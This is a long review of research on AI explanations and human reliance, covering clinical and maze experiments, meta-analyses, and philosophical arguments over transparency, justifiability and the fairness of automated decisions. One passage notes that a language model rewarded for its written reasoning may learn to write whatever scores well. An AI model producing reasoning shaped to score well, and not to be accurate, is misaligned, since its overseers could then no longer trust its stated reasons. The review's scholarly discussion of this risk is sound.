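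Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. This last difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit from explanations, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not offset the 11.3-point loss.

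According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased model attending to irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A researcher checking the model for shortcuts would probably have seen the problem, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the COVID-19 models, but clinicians who were trying to diagnose one patient mostly did not act on it.

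Other medical studies have produced mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affect performance, and found improvement in five, no effect in six and harm in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates one study as relatively strong. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The last gain was not statistically significant.

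In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians' confidence rose when explanations were added, but their reliance on the system and their reported trust in it did not change significantly. Some of them may have become more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking an explanation is worth the effort, rather than just being bad at using explanations. If checking takes about as long as doing the task alone, many people will accept the advice unchecked.

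The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

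In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance, and the 95% intervals for both effects included zero. In large mazes, where finding the way out alone took much more effort, it reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76).

The form of the explanation also mattered. Some people got the same route in words, as a long list such as "left, left, up, right", and accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. For a group at the other extreme, the researchers turned the rest of the route blue wherever it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong suggestion, though it had only 15 people.

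Higher rewards also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 114 people took part and a correct answer earned either one cent or 50 cents. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking its suggestion can gain a person at most 10 cents on average at the higher reward, but at most a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

On this account, people may check less as AI systems improve, and so miss a larger share of the remaining errors. With the same reward of 50 cents, checking an AI that is right 98% of the time gains a person at most one cent on average. Checking less will often be a sensible way to save effort, but a hospital may not want its doctors to do so when a single error could kill a patient.

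### Explanations that let people verify the answer

When an AI suggests an exit from a maze and highlights a route to it, a person can check the suggestion by following the route. It hardly matters whether the AI found the exit that way. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) make the more general claim that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

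They compare the maze to a type of mathematical problem whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a very long time. But anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

If a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer. Most explanations of AI outputs don't allow this. If a system labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader learns why the system chose that label but not whether it is right, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. Both explanations highlight words in a text, so the technique doesn't determine whether the reader can verify the answer.

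Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where explanations let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This was true of only three of the other 24 results. Those three include results from Bansal and colleagues, and in all three, people and AI together also did better than either alone when no explanations were given.

Fok and Weld found this pattern by sorting experiments whose results were already known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance. The experiments also suggest that an explanation that enables verification may not help if verifying takes too long, as with the written routes.

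Fok and Weld's claim is also narrower than it may sound. They allow for degrees of verification, and their claim is about a person and an AI together outperforming either one alone, which is harder than improving on unexplained advice. The explanations of deceptive text improved people's decisions, presumably without proving that any text was deceptive, and a doctor can likewise benefit from a clue that falls short of verification.

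The hospital could apply the idea to its referral letters. If the language model marks a letter as urgent and quotes the line "fainted twice this week", the doctor can check in seconds whether the line is there and whether it justifies an urgent appointment. But if the system predicts that a patient's cancer will return, no explanation can let her verify the prediction today, because the outcome also depends on things nobody can yet observe. Such predictions are often the ones she most needs help with.

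### What the pooled studies show

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks into one estimate. Across studies with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Explanations that listed important features, gave counterfactuals or showed similar examples did not differ significantly in their effect.

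Another group of estimates compares people using AI with either the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the abstract of which The Living Library reproduces, obtained a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, so on a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten points, this figure means scoring 2.3 points lower. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, separating studies that told people the correct answer after each case from studies that did not.

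| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments (Vaccaro and colleagues) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With explanations, without feedback (Berger and colleagues) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback (Berger and colleagues) | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

These negative figures are compatible with Haag's small gain because the two use different baselines. If explanations raised the doctor's score from 78 correct diagnoses to 79, she would do better than with unexplained advice but still worse than the system alone, which gets 80 right.

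The difference between the last two rows suggests that people need to learn when explanations are a good guide. Someone who repeatedly sees the AI make mistakes when it highlights bones can start to treat highlighted bones as a warning. This fits the verification idea, with people learning from experience what a single explanation does not show.

However, only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a good reason for caution. They gave feedback after every answer, and people who saw the AI's explanations did better than either people or the AI working alone, but people who worked with the AI without explanations did just as well.

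### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one, so it is especially risky for people to treat explanations as signs of competence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe those that sound plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes offering supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, to counter undue scepticism without encouraging more deference.

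Experiments from 2026 had mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Overall, the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher with explanations (95% interval from no improvement to 33%). The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. This is some evidence that explanations helped people make better decisions, but not that they helped people recognise bad advice.

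More convincing explanations do not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations, and lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, but it agrees with the study's other results.

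Explanations can also affect one kind of decision more than another. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people chose which ideas to advance. Narrative explanations made them especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, so they rejected more ideas that independent experts thought should advance. A hospital might see a similar pattern if its language model explained why some referrals could wait. Delaying an urgent patient is usually a worse mistake than seeing a healthy one early, so an accuracy figure that counts both mistakes equally would understate the harm.

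It may be better to direct people to the evidence itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the system used its explanations somewhat more often, while people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the system less. These are only correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to check the evidence. But quoting the referral letter, as in the example of the patient who fainted, would at least make the evidence easy to check.

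### Good reliance with a bad score

None of these experiments measures justified reliance directly. Suppose the doctor who is right about 70 patients out of 100 cannot tell which of the system's recommendations are wrong. Her most accurate strategy is to follow the system every time, which makes her right about 80. Her relative AI reliance is then 100%, but her relative self-reliance is 0%, the worst possible score. The experiments count each of the 10 correct diagnoses she gives up as overreliance, even though her decision to follow the system was reasonable given the information she had.

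Fok and Weld object to such scores for this reason. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper, and the AI may recommend lending to both. If one repays and the other defaults, then under the usual definition it was appropriate to follow the AI's recommendation for the first applicant but not for the second. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knows. For example, an experienced photographer uses automatic exposure most of the time but overrides it in snow because it often fails there.

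Strategy-graded reliance is much closer to justified reliance, since it depends on grounds and not on luck. The two can still differ because strategy-graded reliance only compares the AI with the person. If a doctor is right half the time and a system 60% of the time, following the system is the better strategy. But if a wrong diagnosis could do serious harm, neither may be reliable enough to act on, and the doctor may need to order another test.

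The experiments still bear on justification because, as Schmidt and Blatt argue, how a person interprets an output affects how reliable their resulting beliefs are. If explanations lead doctors to accept more wrong advice, a hospital cannot use the system's accuracy alone to estimate how often its doctors will be right. Doctors who know about these results also have less reason to be reassured by a sensible-sounding explanation.

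An explanation can contain a good reason that people fail to use. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model's explanation highlighted a bone, which was a defeater for its diagnosis, or at least a reason to doubt it. Clinicians rarely benefited from this information, but that does not show it was worthless. Whether those who followed the model anyway were justified depends partly on whether they should have recognised the warning, which cannot be determined from accuracy scores.

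Most of the experiments were also short. The typical study that Berger and colleagues analysed had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. A doctor who uses the same system for a year may learn how it tends to behave, or may stop reading its explanations.

The results are also weak evidence about developers and auditors, who can spend weeks looking for patterns across thousands of cases. Fok and Weld exclude such work from their claim, and the house-price study includes a small example of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that their model would badly misprice, and found them easy to design because they could see how much the model added for each bathroom. They were using the same weights that distracted the study's participants from the model's mistake.

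## Whether knowing how a decision was reached is worth having

The house-price experiments suggest that knowing how a system works is valuable for its benefits, which differ from person to person. Philosophers call this kind of value *instrumental*. Something has *final* value if it is worth having for its own sake, as most people think happiness is.

To test whether transparency is valuable for its own sake, imagine two hospitals that treat the same patients equally well and make the same mistakes. At one, staff can open a file with every parameter of the diagnostic system, but nobody ever does. The unopened file does not seem to make that hospital better. The answer would be less obvious if the staff studied the file and came to understand the system, because many philosophers think understanding is valuable for its own sake.

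In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as surely as a guide who knows the way. Linda Zagzebski argued similarly against reliabilists that a good espresso tastes no better because a reliable machine made it. Understanding is a better candidate for something valuable for its own sake, because it involves grasping how facts depend on one another. A doctor and her patient may both have a true and well-grounded belief that chemotherapy would not prolong his life. He believes it because she told him, but she can also work out what would follow if the tumour were smaller. Alison Hills counts the ability to reach the right conclusion about similar cases as part of understanding why something is so.

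But this ability is useful, so the example does not show that understanding has value apart from its usefulness. Perhaps understanding how the universe began is valuable for its own sake. Understanding why a network ranked one patient above another seems much less valuable in this way, and a hospital could not excuse a missed cancer by saying that its staff understood the system that missed it. The case for transparency therefore rests mainly on what it helps people to do.

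### Why a decision was made and why it is right

A *motivating* reason is what moved someone to act, and a *normative* reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood because the transfusion service will test it for an infection he thinks he has. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his own doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

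The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu used this distinction in 2026 to argue that every reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justifiability. Transparency reveals how a system reached a decision, while justifiability is the system's ability to help people understand why the decision is correct, for instance because a treatment suits the patient's priorities. They imagine a black box that makes recommendations and a second model, trained on medicine, moral philosophy and other relevant subjects, that writes an argument for each recommendation. The argument need not match how the black box reached it.

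In the main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would probably cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend it because most patients would accept these side effects. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity. This explanation is true but doesn't help Dave decide. The justification for palliative care is that he comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food with his community. Susan had information about his background but overlooked its importance.

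Ethnicity is a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for what matters. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a real system that allocated healthcare resources using patients' expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. The system predicted spending accurately, but it underestimated Black patients' needs because they were much sicker than white patients with the same spending. If a Black patient with five chronic illnesses and a white patient with three were each expected to cost $8,000 next year, the system would treat their needs as equal.

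Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that we can't tell whether the system's allocations were right just from knowing how it calculated spending. That depends on whether resources should go to the patients who need them most or to those who would benefit most, and spending might be a better proxy for benefit than for need. They are right that this is a moral question. But the case also supports transparency, because knowing that the system predicted spending gives us some idea of what to compare it with and what to change. A model that wrote a separate justification for each patient could have produced sensible arguments about diabetes and blood pressure without mentioning spending.

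Baum and colleagues had proposed a different kind of second model in 2022. It would report the motivating reasons a person would have had if they had decided on the same basis, and the user would compare these with the normative reasons. Susan would then learn that Dave's ethnicity had counted in favour of palliative care, and might wrongly reject good advice. But if the recommendation came from a prejudice in the training data, the same report would give her good reason to be suspicious. Muralidharan and Savulescu's model would help her more when the advice is right, but could leave her unaware of such a prejudice.

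### Whether justifications make transparency unnecessary

Muralidharan and Savulescu go through the main goals that people pursue through transparency and argue that justifiability serves each at least as well.

| Goal | Muralidharan and Savulescu's argument |
|---|---|
| Fair procedures | Auditors can check whether the justifications for similar cases are consistent |
| Knowing how to get a better decision | Reasonable standards are easier to meet than a flawed system's own criteria, which may include race |
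| Challenging a decision | What matters is whether the decision meets the right standards, not how the system reached it |
| Trust | Transparency does not make a system more reliable, but a poor justification can alert users to a mistake |

Even if all four arguments succeed, they do not show that transparency is unnecessary. Justifiability alone would have to serve each goal as well as justifiability and transparency together, and one of Muralidharan and Savulescu's own examples suggests that it doesn't. A bank's system gives a credit score below 700 as its reason for refusing applicants, but the cutoff it uses for Indian applicants is 710. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710, so every decision fits the stated rule. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the procedure fair because the banker makes the final decision and applies one rule to everyone. If the system recommended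 refusing an Indian applicant with a score of 705, they argue, the banker would notice that the justification did not fit.

Perhaps she would, but inspecting the system would let the bank correct the cutoff before that applicant arrived. An audit of past justifications would find nothing wrong, since they are all consistent. A made-up application could also expose the problem, but only if someone thought to try a score in that narrow range.

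Babic and colleagues also defend justifiability, but think that people should generally write the justifications. They argue that the facts in a model's training data cannot determine which moral principles to adopt, and neither can majority opinion, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They also want justifications to cover the overall distribution of benefits and harms. In one example, a system ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. It puts 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Explaining how the system calculated one patient's position would do little to justify this ranking.

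Babic and colleagues compare reviewing an AI decision to hearing an appeal. An appeal judge assesses the trial judge's stated reasons without trying to discover what motivated her. Babic and colleagues concede an exception when there is evidence that she took a bribe, and this exception matters a great deal for AI. A bribe shows that the decision may not have depended on the evidence in the case, however good the stated reasons are. A hospital learns something similar when it discovers that its AI system has been recognising the portable scanner used for the sickest patients.

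Another of their examples is an open, simple algorithm that allocates organs sensibly, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this rule would trust the algorithm less, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. Being able to inspect the algorithm is useful because people might otherwise go on trusting it when it did not deserve their trust.

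### What an argument adds to a track record

A critic might object that a justification adds nothing to a good record. Suppose that adviser A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while adviser B is right 80% of the time and argues for its answers. When the two disagree, it seems that a doctor should follow A. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that B's argument may contain a defeater, a reason to doubt A's answer, which makes it more likely that this is one of the 1% of cases A gets wrong.

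Bayes's rule gives the size of the effect. Before the doctor hears from B, the odds that A is right are 99 to 1. Suppose B's counterargument is fifty times likelier when A is wrong than when A is right. The odds become 99 to 50, so the probability that A is right is

99 / (99 + 50) ≈ 66%

A is still more likely to be right than wrong. But if the stakes are high enough that the doctor needs more than 90% confidence to act, she should no longer follow A without another test. A conclusive reason, such as proof that A used another patient's blood results, would justify ignoring A's answer altogether.

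A factor of 50 is hard to reach. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the advisers' errors are independent. B then disagrees with A 80% of the time when A is wrong and 20% of the time when A is right, so disagreement alone provides a factor of 4. B's argument has to provide the remaining factor of 12.5. It would if B's arguments convinced the doctor 90% of the time when B was right and about 7% of the time when B was wrong. If B were eloquent enough to convince her 60% of the time when it was wrong, the argument would add a factor of only 1.5.

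| What the doctor gets from B | Times likelier if A is wrong | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement without an argument | 4 | 96% |
| An argument that would convince her 60% of the time if B were wrong | 6 | 94% |
| An argument that would convince her 7% of the time if B were wrong | 50 | 66% |

The value of B's arguments thus depends on how well the doctor can tell good ones from bad. If she wrongly believes that she is hard to fool, she will abandon A far too readily.

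Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that people can be fooled, but reply that an argument's quality is separate from people's ability to recognise it, and that developers should make systems reliable as well as justifiable. They also think that people are better at finding mistakes in others' arguments than in their own, which is why journals use peer review. They argue that any attempt to justify a wrong decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert may notice.

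The mistake can be an omission, though, and omissions are hard to notice. Suppose the system had wrongly recommended chemotherapy for Dave. Its argument could have cited the extra years of life and most patients' willingness to accept mouth ulcers, and every sentence could have been true. To see the mistake, Susan would have had to notice that the argument ignored Dave's love of food, which she had overlooked herself.

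Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu press this worry in *Critical Engagement* by imagining a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to justify all her decisions. Since he can make almost any conclusion sound convincing, his arguments give her patients no reason to trust her more. A language model that justifies every recommendation another system makes, good or bad, is much like the rhetorician. The experiments in which people treated explanations as signs of competence suggest that many users would not be sceptical enough. A model that reasoned well and pointed out the other system's mistakes would be very valuable. But if it could also predict accurately, Lim and colleagues wonder why it should not make the recommendations itself.

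### What doctors can learn from a system's workings

Savulescu is an author of all three papers, but *Critical Engagement* is much more favourable to transparency than the other two. It argues that transparency lets doctors engage critically with a system by examining why it made a recommendation and deciding whether those reasons should change their own judgement. In one example, a doctor learns that a patient's ethnicity contributed to a recommendation she disagrees with. She investigates, finds that the patient's ethnicity is associated with a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

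Ethnicity is a useful clue here because this doctor investigates further, whereas it was no help to Dave as an explanation. Ethnicity itself does not justify the treatment in either case, so Muralidharan and Savulescu are right that an explanation is not a justification. But an explanation can help a doctor find a justification, and what she learns may help her with other patients.

Knowing how an AI system reached a decision can also lead to new medical knowledge. Lim and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrest patients treated with a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. An AI model associated these patients' outcomes with creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys are working. This led to a new score for deciding whom to treat with the machine, although further research was needed to explain why creatinine matters. Individual practitioners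 can learn too. A nurse may sense that a patient is going into cardiac arrest without being able to say why. If the system identifies the breathing pattern behind its warning, the nurse can look out for that pattern in future.

Justifications can also teach people things. But Lim and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation of a successful system describes a way of reaching conclusions that has already worked in many cases, while a justification constructed to fit one conclusion has no record of successful predictions.

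This advantage is real, but a system can succeed as a whole even if some of its parts are unsound. The pneumonia models predicted deaths well, yet one of them contained a rule that could have led a doctor to believe that asthma is protective. Doctors can also read too much into an explanation. Lim and colleagues discuss an example in which a system recommends palliative care for a patient called Hal partly because he plays badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active lifestyle, which could lead to a useful conversation about what he values. But the link might equally be an accident of the training data, in which case the doctor would be inventing a justification, as the rhetorician does.

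They also describe a dilemma for a doctor who disagrees with an accurate but opaque system. She can follow her own judgement, which is more likely to be wrong, or defer without knowing where she went wrong, which they think may compromise her integrity to some degree. The harm to her integrity seems overstated. Doctors often defer to specialists and laboratory tests without betraying their convictions, and this doctor could also be guided by a record of who was right in earlier disagreements. Deferring does mean she misses a chance to learn.

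Lim and colleagues treat the value of transparency in medical AI as instrumental, to be weighed against accuracy and efficiency. They do not claim that transparency is necessary for justified use, or that hospitals should always prefer it. Transparency counts for less in an emergency, where a doctor who stops to examine the system's reasoning may lose time the patient needs.

### Whether people meet the standard set for machines

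The alternative to an opaque AI system is often a person, and Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people are opaque too. A loan officer may be swayed by how well an applicant dresses, and a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they decided as they did. Society still accepts their stated reasons without asking what happened in their brains.

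Zerilli and colleagues, like Esposito, conclude that machines should generally have to give the same kind of reasons as people, not an account of their internal workings. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in some fields, even if it was less accurate. They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on who or what is deciding. They allow that a higher standard for machines could be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Other researchers, quoted by the British Psychological Society, warn that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people could harm social welfare when the algorithms are opaque but more accurate.

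If the argument works, it shows that transparency is no more necessary for machines than for people. It does not show that transparency is worthless, because being unable to inspect a judge's brain is no reason to ignore a network that people can inspect.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, make a similar point using the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to lower the nose, as one might explain a person's action, omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

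One argument is that people can often examine and change an algorithm's design, which they cannot do with a human brain. On this view, we are more responsible for algorithms and so have a default reason to hold them to a higher standard. Other considerations can override that reason, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system.

The aircraft example is persuasive partly because engineers chose the faulty design and could read it. Nobody chooses a neural network's parameters this way, and reading them may explain very little. The argument also supports access for investigators more than for passengers, who could not have used a diagram of the sensors. Still, the argument gives developers a good reason to keep systems open to people who may have to find a fault.

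In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) answers Zerilli and colleagues differently, by questioning whether people are as opaque as AI systems. He starts with experiments that others had used to show how poorly people know their own reasons. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding. But when they later chose between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had given reasons for. In another experiment, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. The resulting change of view often lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

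Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she has an incentive to apply the rule she stated. Even if experience was not her real reason at first, it may become one. An explanation model like LIME has no such effect on the system it explains. If it attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when the system used ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it.

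This is a real difference, though Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent. He takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as evidence that people usually live up to their stated reasons. That evidence is weak, because few people can compare a manager's decisions. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a manager could apply a bad rule to everyone.

His argument applies less well to language models that explain their answers. A stated reason may shape a model's later answers in the same conversation, because text the model has already written can influence what it writes next. But a new conversation normally starts without that text, so the reason won't constrain the model's answer about the next patient. The hospital can make the commitment instead, by checking whether the system follows its stated reasons and correcting or withdrawing the system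 if it doesn't.

### How demands for reasons can change them

Requiring people to give reasons in public can have bad effects. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can reduce the grounds for trust because it encourages deception. People who know that others will read everything they write "may massage the truth", she said, and employers may write bland, uninformative references.

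Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that O'Neill underestimated the harm. Many of an expert's reasons are inaccessible to the public, because assessing them takes training or because they rest on trained intuition. For example, a skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact. Experts who must justify their actions in terms anyone can understand come under pressure to misreport their reasons or change what they do.

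Nguyen distinguishes three effects. In *deception*, experts act as before and invent reasons for the public, as when a doctor follows her instincts and then fits the paperwork to the official criteria. In *limitation*, they choose only among options they can defend publicly. A public arts funder might support only plays that will sell enough tickets, but still choose the best of these. In *guidance*, experts adopt the public measure as their goal, so the funder picks the plays that will sell the most tickets.

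These effects can defeat the purpose of the oversight. The ratings organisation Charity Navigator long judged charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads, which pushed some to employ too few people to work effectively. A US government report rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by the number of arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty also reduces trafficking, but it leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so successful policies counted as failures.

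Nguyen wants to keep transparency because it also exposes corruption, bias and error. He thinks people need both trust and transparency, that each limits the other, and that no arrangement avoids the drawbacks of both.

These arguments are about people and institutions, and much of what they rely on does not apply to artifacts. A diagnostic network does not fear criticism, and publishing its parameters does not change its outputs. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy, which might justify a double standard. Nguyen's argument also supports a double standard, since close scrutiny can make a doctor worse at her job but cannot make a finished network perform worse.

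However, the same pressures can affect the people who build and use the network. If a regulator required explanations every patient could follow, developers might leave out a subtle pattern in a scan that improved the diagnosis but nobody could put into words. If a hospital bought whichever system had the highest published accuracy, developers might concentrate on typical patients and neglect atypical ones. Developers who reward a language model's written reasoning can also unintentionally produce something like O'Neill's deception, if the model learns to write whatever scores well.

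Doctors may be the most exposed to pressure to defer to an AI system. Suppose a hospital requires a written reason whenever a doctor overrules the system. "The system rated the risk as low" is much easier to defend to a manager than "the baby looked ill". Even a paediatrician with excellent judgement may then follow the system when she should overrule it, and her reliance on it will look well founded in the hospital's records.

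Nguyen expects less distortion when experts explain themselves to other experts, who need less translation, though a whole profession can share a bias that only outsiders would question. AI systems could likewise be explained differently to different audiences, with trained auditors examining how a system works and patients receiving reasons they can use. Doctors could give those reasons even if the system remained opaque. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that this is possible as long as AI supports human decisions rather than largely replacing them, because a doctor who has done more than check the system's output can explain the decision herself.

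## What the people affected by a decision are owed

A doctor who can explain a decision to her patient may also owe him that explanation. If so, she could have excellent grounds for believing a system's output and still wrong the patient by acting on it. Even Durán and Jongsma, prominent defenders of opaque systems, hold that an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its results but is not enough to justify her in acting on them.

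### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Suppose it predicts a raised risk, and every doctor on the ward is justified in believing it. Some would give antibiotics at once, to avoid treating an infection too late. Others would wait for symptoms, to avoid exposing a baby who may never develop sepsis to the drugs' side effects. Both groups put safety first and can cite the prediction, but the algorithm's accuracy doesn't determine which risk is worse.

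The same gap would exist if the algorithm were transparent, but Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that opacity makes it harder to deal with. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, the doctor and patient have little way of knowing whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma would have the system rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, so that patients can choose according to their own values. They attribute the loss of autonomy to a lack of choice rather than to opacity. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that doctors must at least understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

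*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) also accepts that reliability can justify belief, but argues that a decision with serious consequences for a person needs moral justification as well. New information must be able to overturn the decision, the person must be able to contest it, and someone must be accountable for it. The paper describes a prisoner who receives a longer sentence because of a risk score. The score reflects how often people in a similar group were rearrested, and the prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances.

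A transparent model could also have this problem, which Smart and colleagues blame on opacity. A printed formula that adds two points for each previous conviction can't take into account that the prisoner has stopped drinking. He needs a judge who will hear this and has the authority to depart from the score. Smart and colleagues propose a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, which would provide such a judge and could be used with either an opaque or a transparent model. This leaves open what the prisoner needs to know about the score to use such a procedure.

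### Good outcomes and fair procedures

*Accuracy is not all you need!* interprets the main defences of opaque AI as appeals to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. Criminal trials, the usual example, sometimes convict innocent people, but they are just if they mostly convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure consistently. By the same reasoning, a misdiagnosed patient would have no complaint against a hospital that used a sufficiently accurate system in the same way for everyone.

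The paper first replies to this argument that even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to want explanations. Outcomes depend on how people use a system as well as on its accuracy. In one study, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI, and those with a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate. Institutions must also correct mistakes, and it is easier to show that the reasoning behind a decision was wrong if you know what it was. But the paper accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results once all this is taken into account, the argument from outcomes favours using it.

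Other accounts of procedural justice give people a claim that does not depend on outcomes. Meyerson and Mackenzie argue that defendants must have an opportunity to be heard even when the right result does not require it. If a court assessed documents so well that hearing the defendant never changed its verdict, many of us would still think it wrong to convict her without letting her speak. If that is right, greater accuracy cannot make up for the lack of a hearing. This argument supports a right to be heard more directly than a right to an explanation, though it is hard to answer a case without knowing what it is.

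The paper's own solution is to change what the AI system does. At one health insurance company, software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee evaluates each remaining claim without AI assistance, and the company pays many of these too. People whose claims the software approves have nothing to contest, and anyone whose claim fails can get an explanation from the employee who rejected it. A bank could handle loan applications the same way.

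This works only if approving one person does not mean refusing another. If software automatically gives the only available kidney to one patient, it has in effect refused everyone else, and no person can explain why. The insurance employee also knows that the software did not approve the claim, which could influence her, although the company presents such claims as complicated rather than suspicious.

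### Reasons that citizens could accept

Public reason is Rawls's idea that institutions with power over people who disagree about religion and morality should justify their decisions with reasons that all those people could reasonably accept. In 2021 Jocelyn Maclure argued that public reason requires a strong legal duty for organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

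One objection is that human reasoning is opaque too. Maclure replies that people make important decisions within institutions, where court proceedings and administrative reviews fill the gaps in what any one person can explain. Opaque AI has no equivalent, because researchers cannot translate a piece of its code into reasons in ordinary language.

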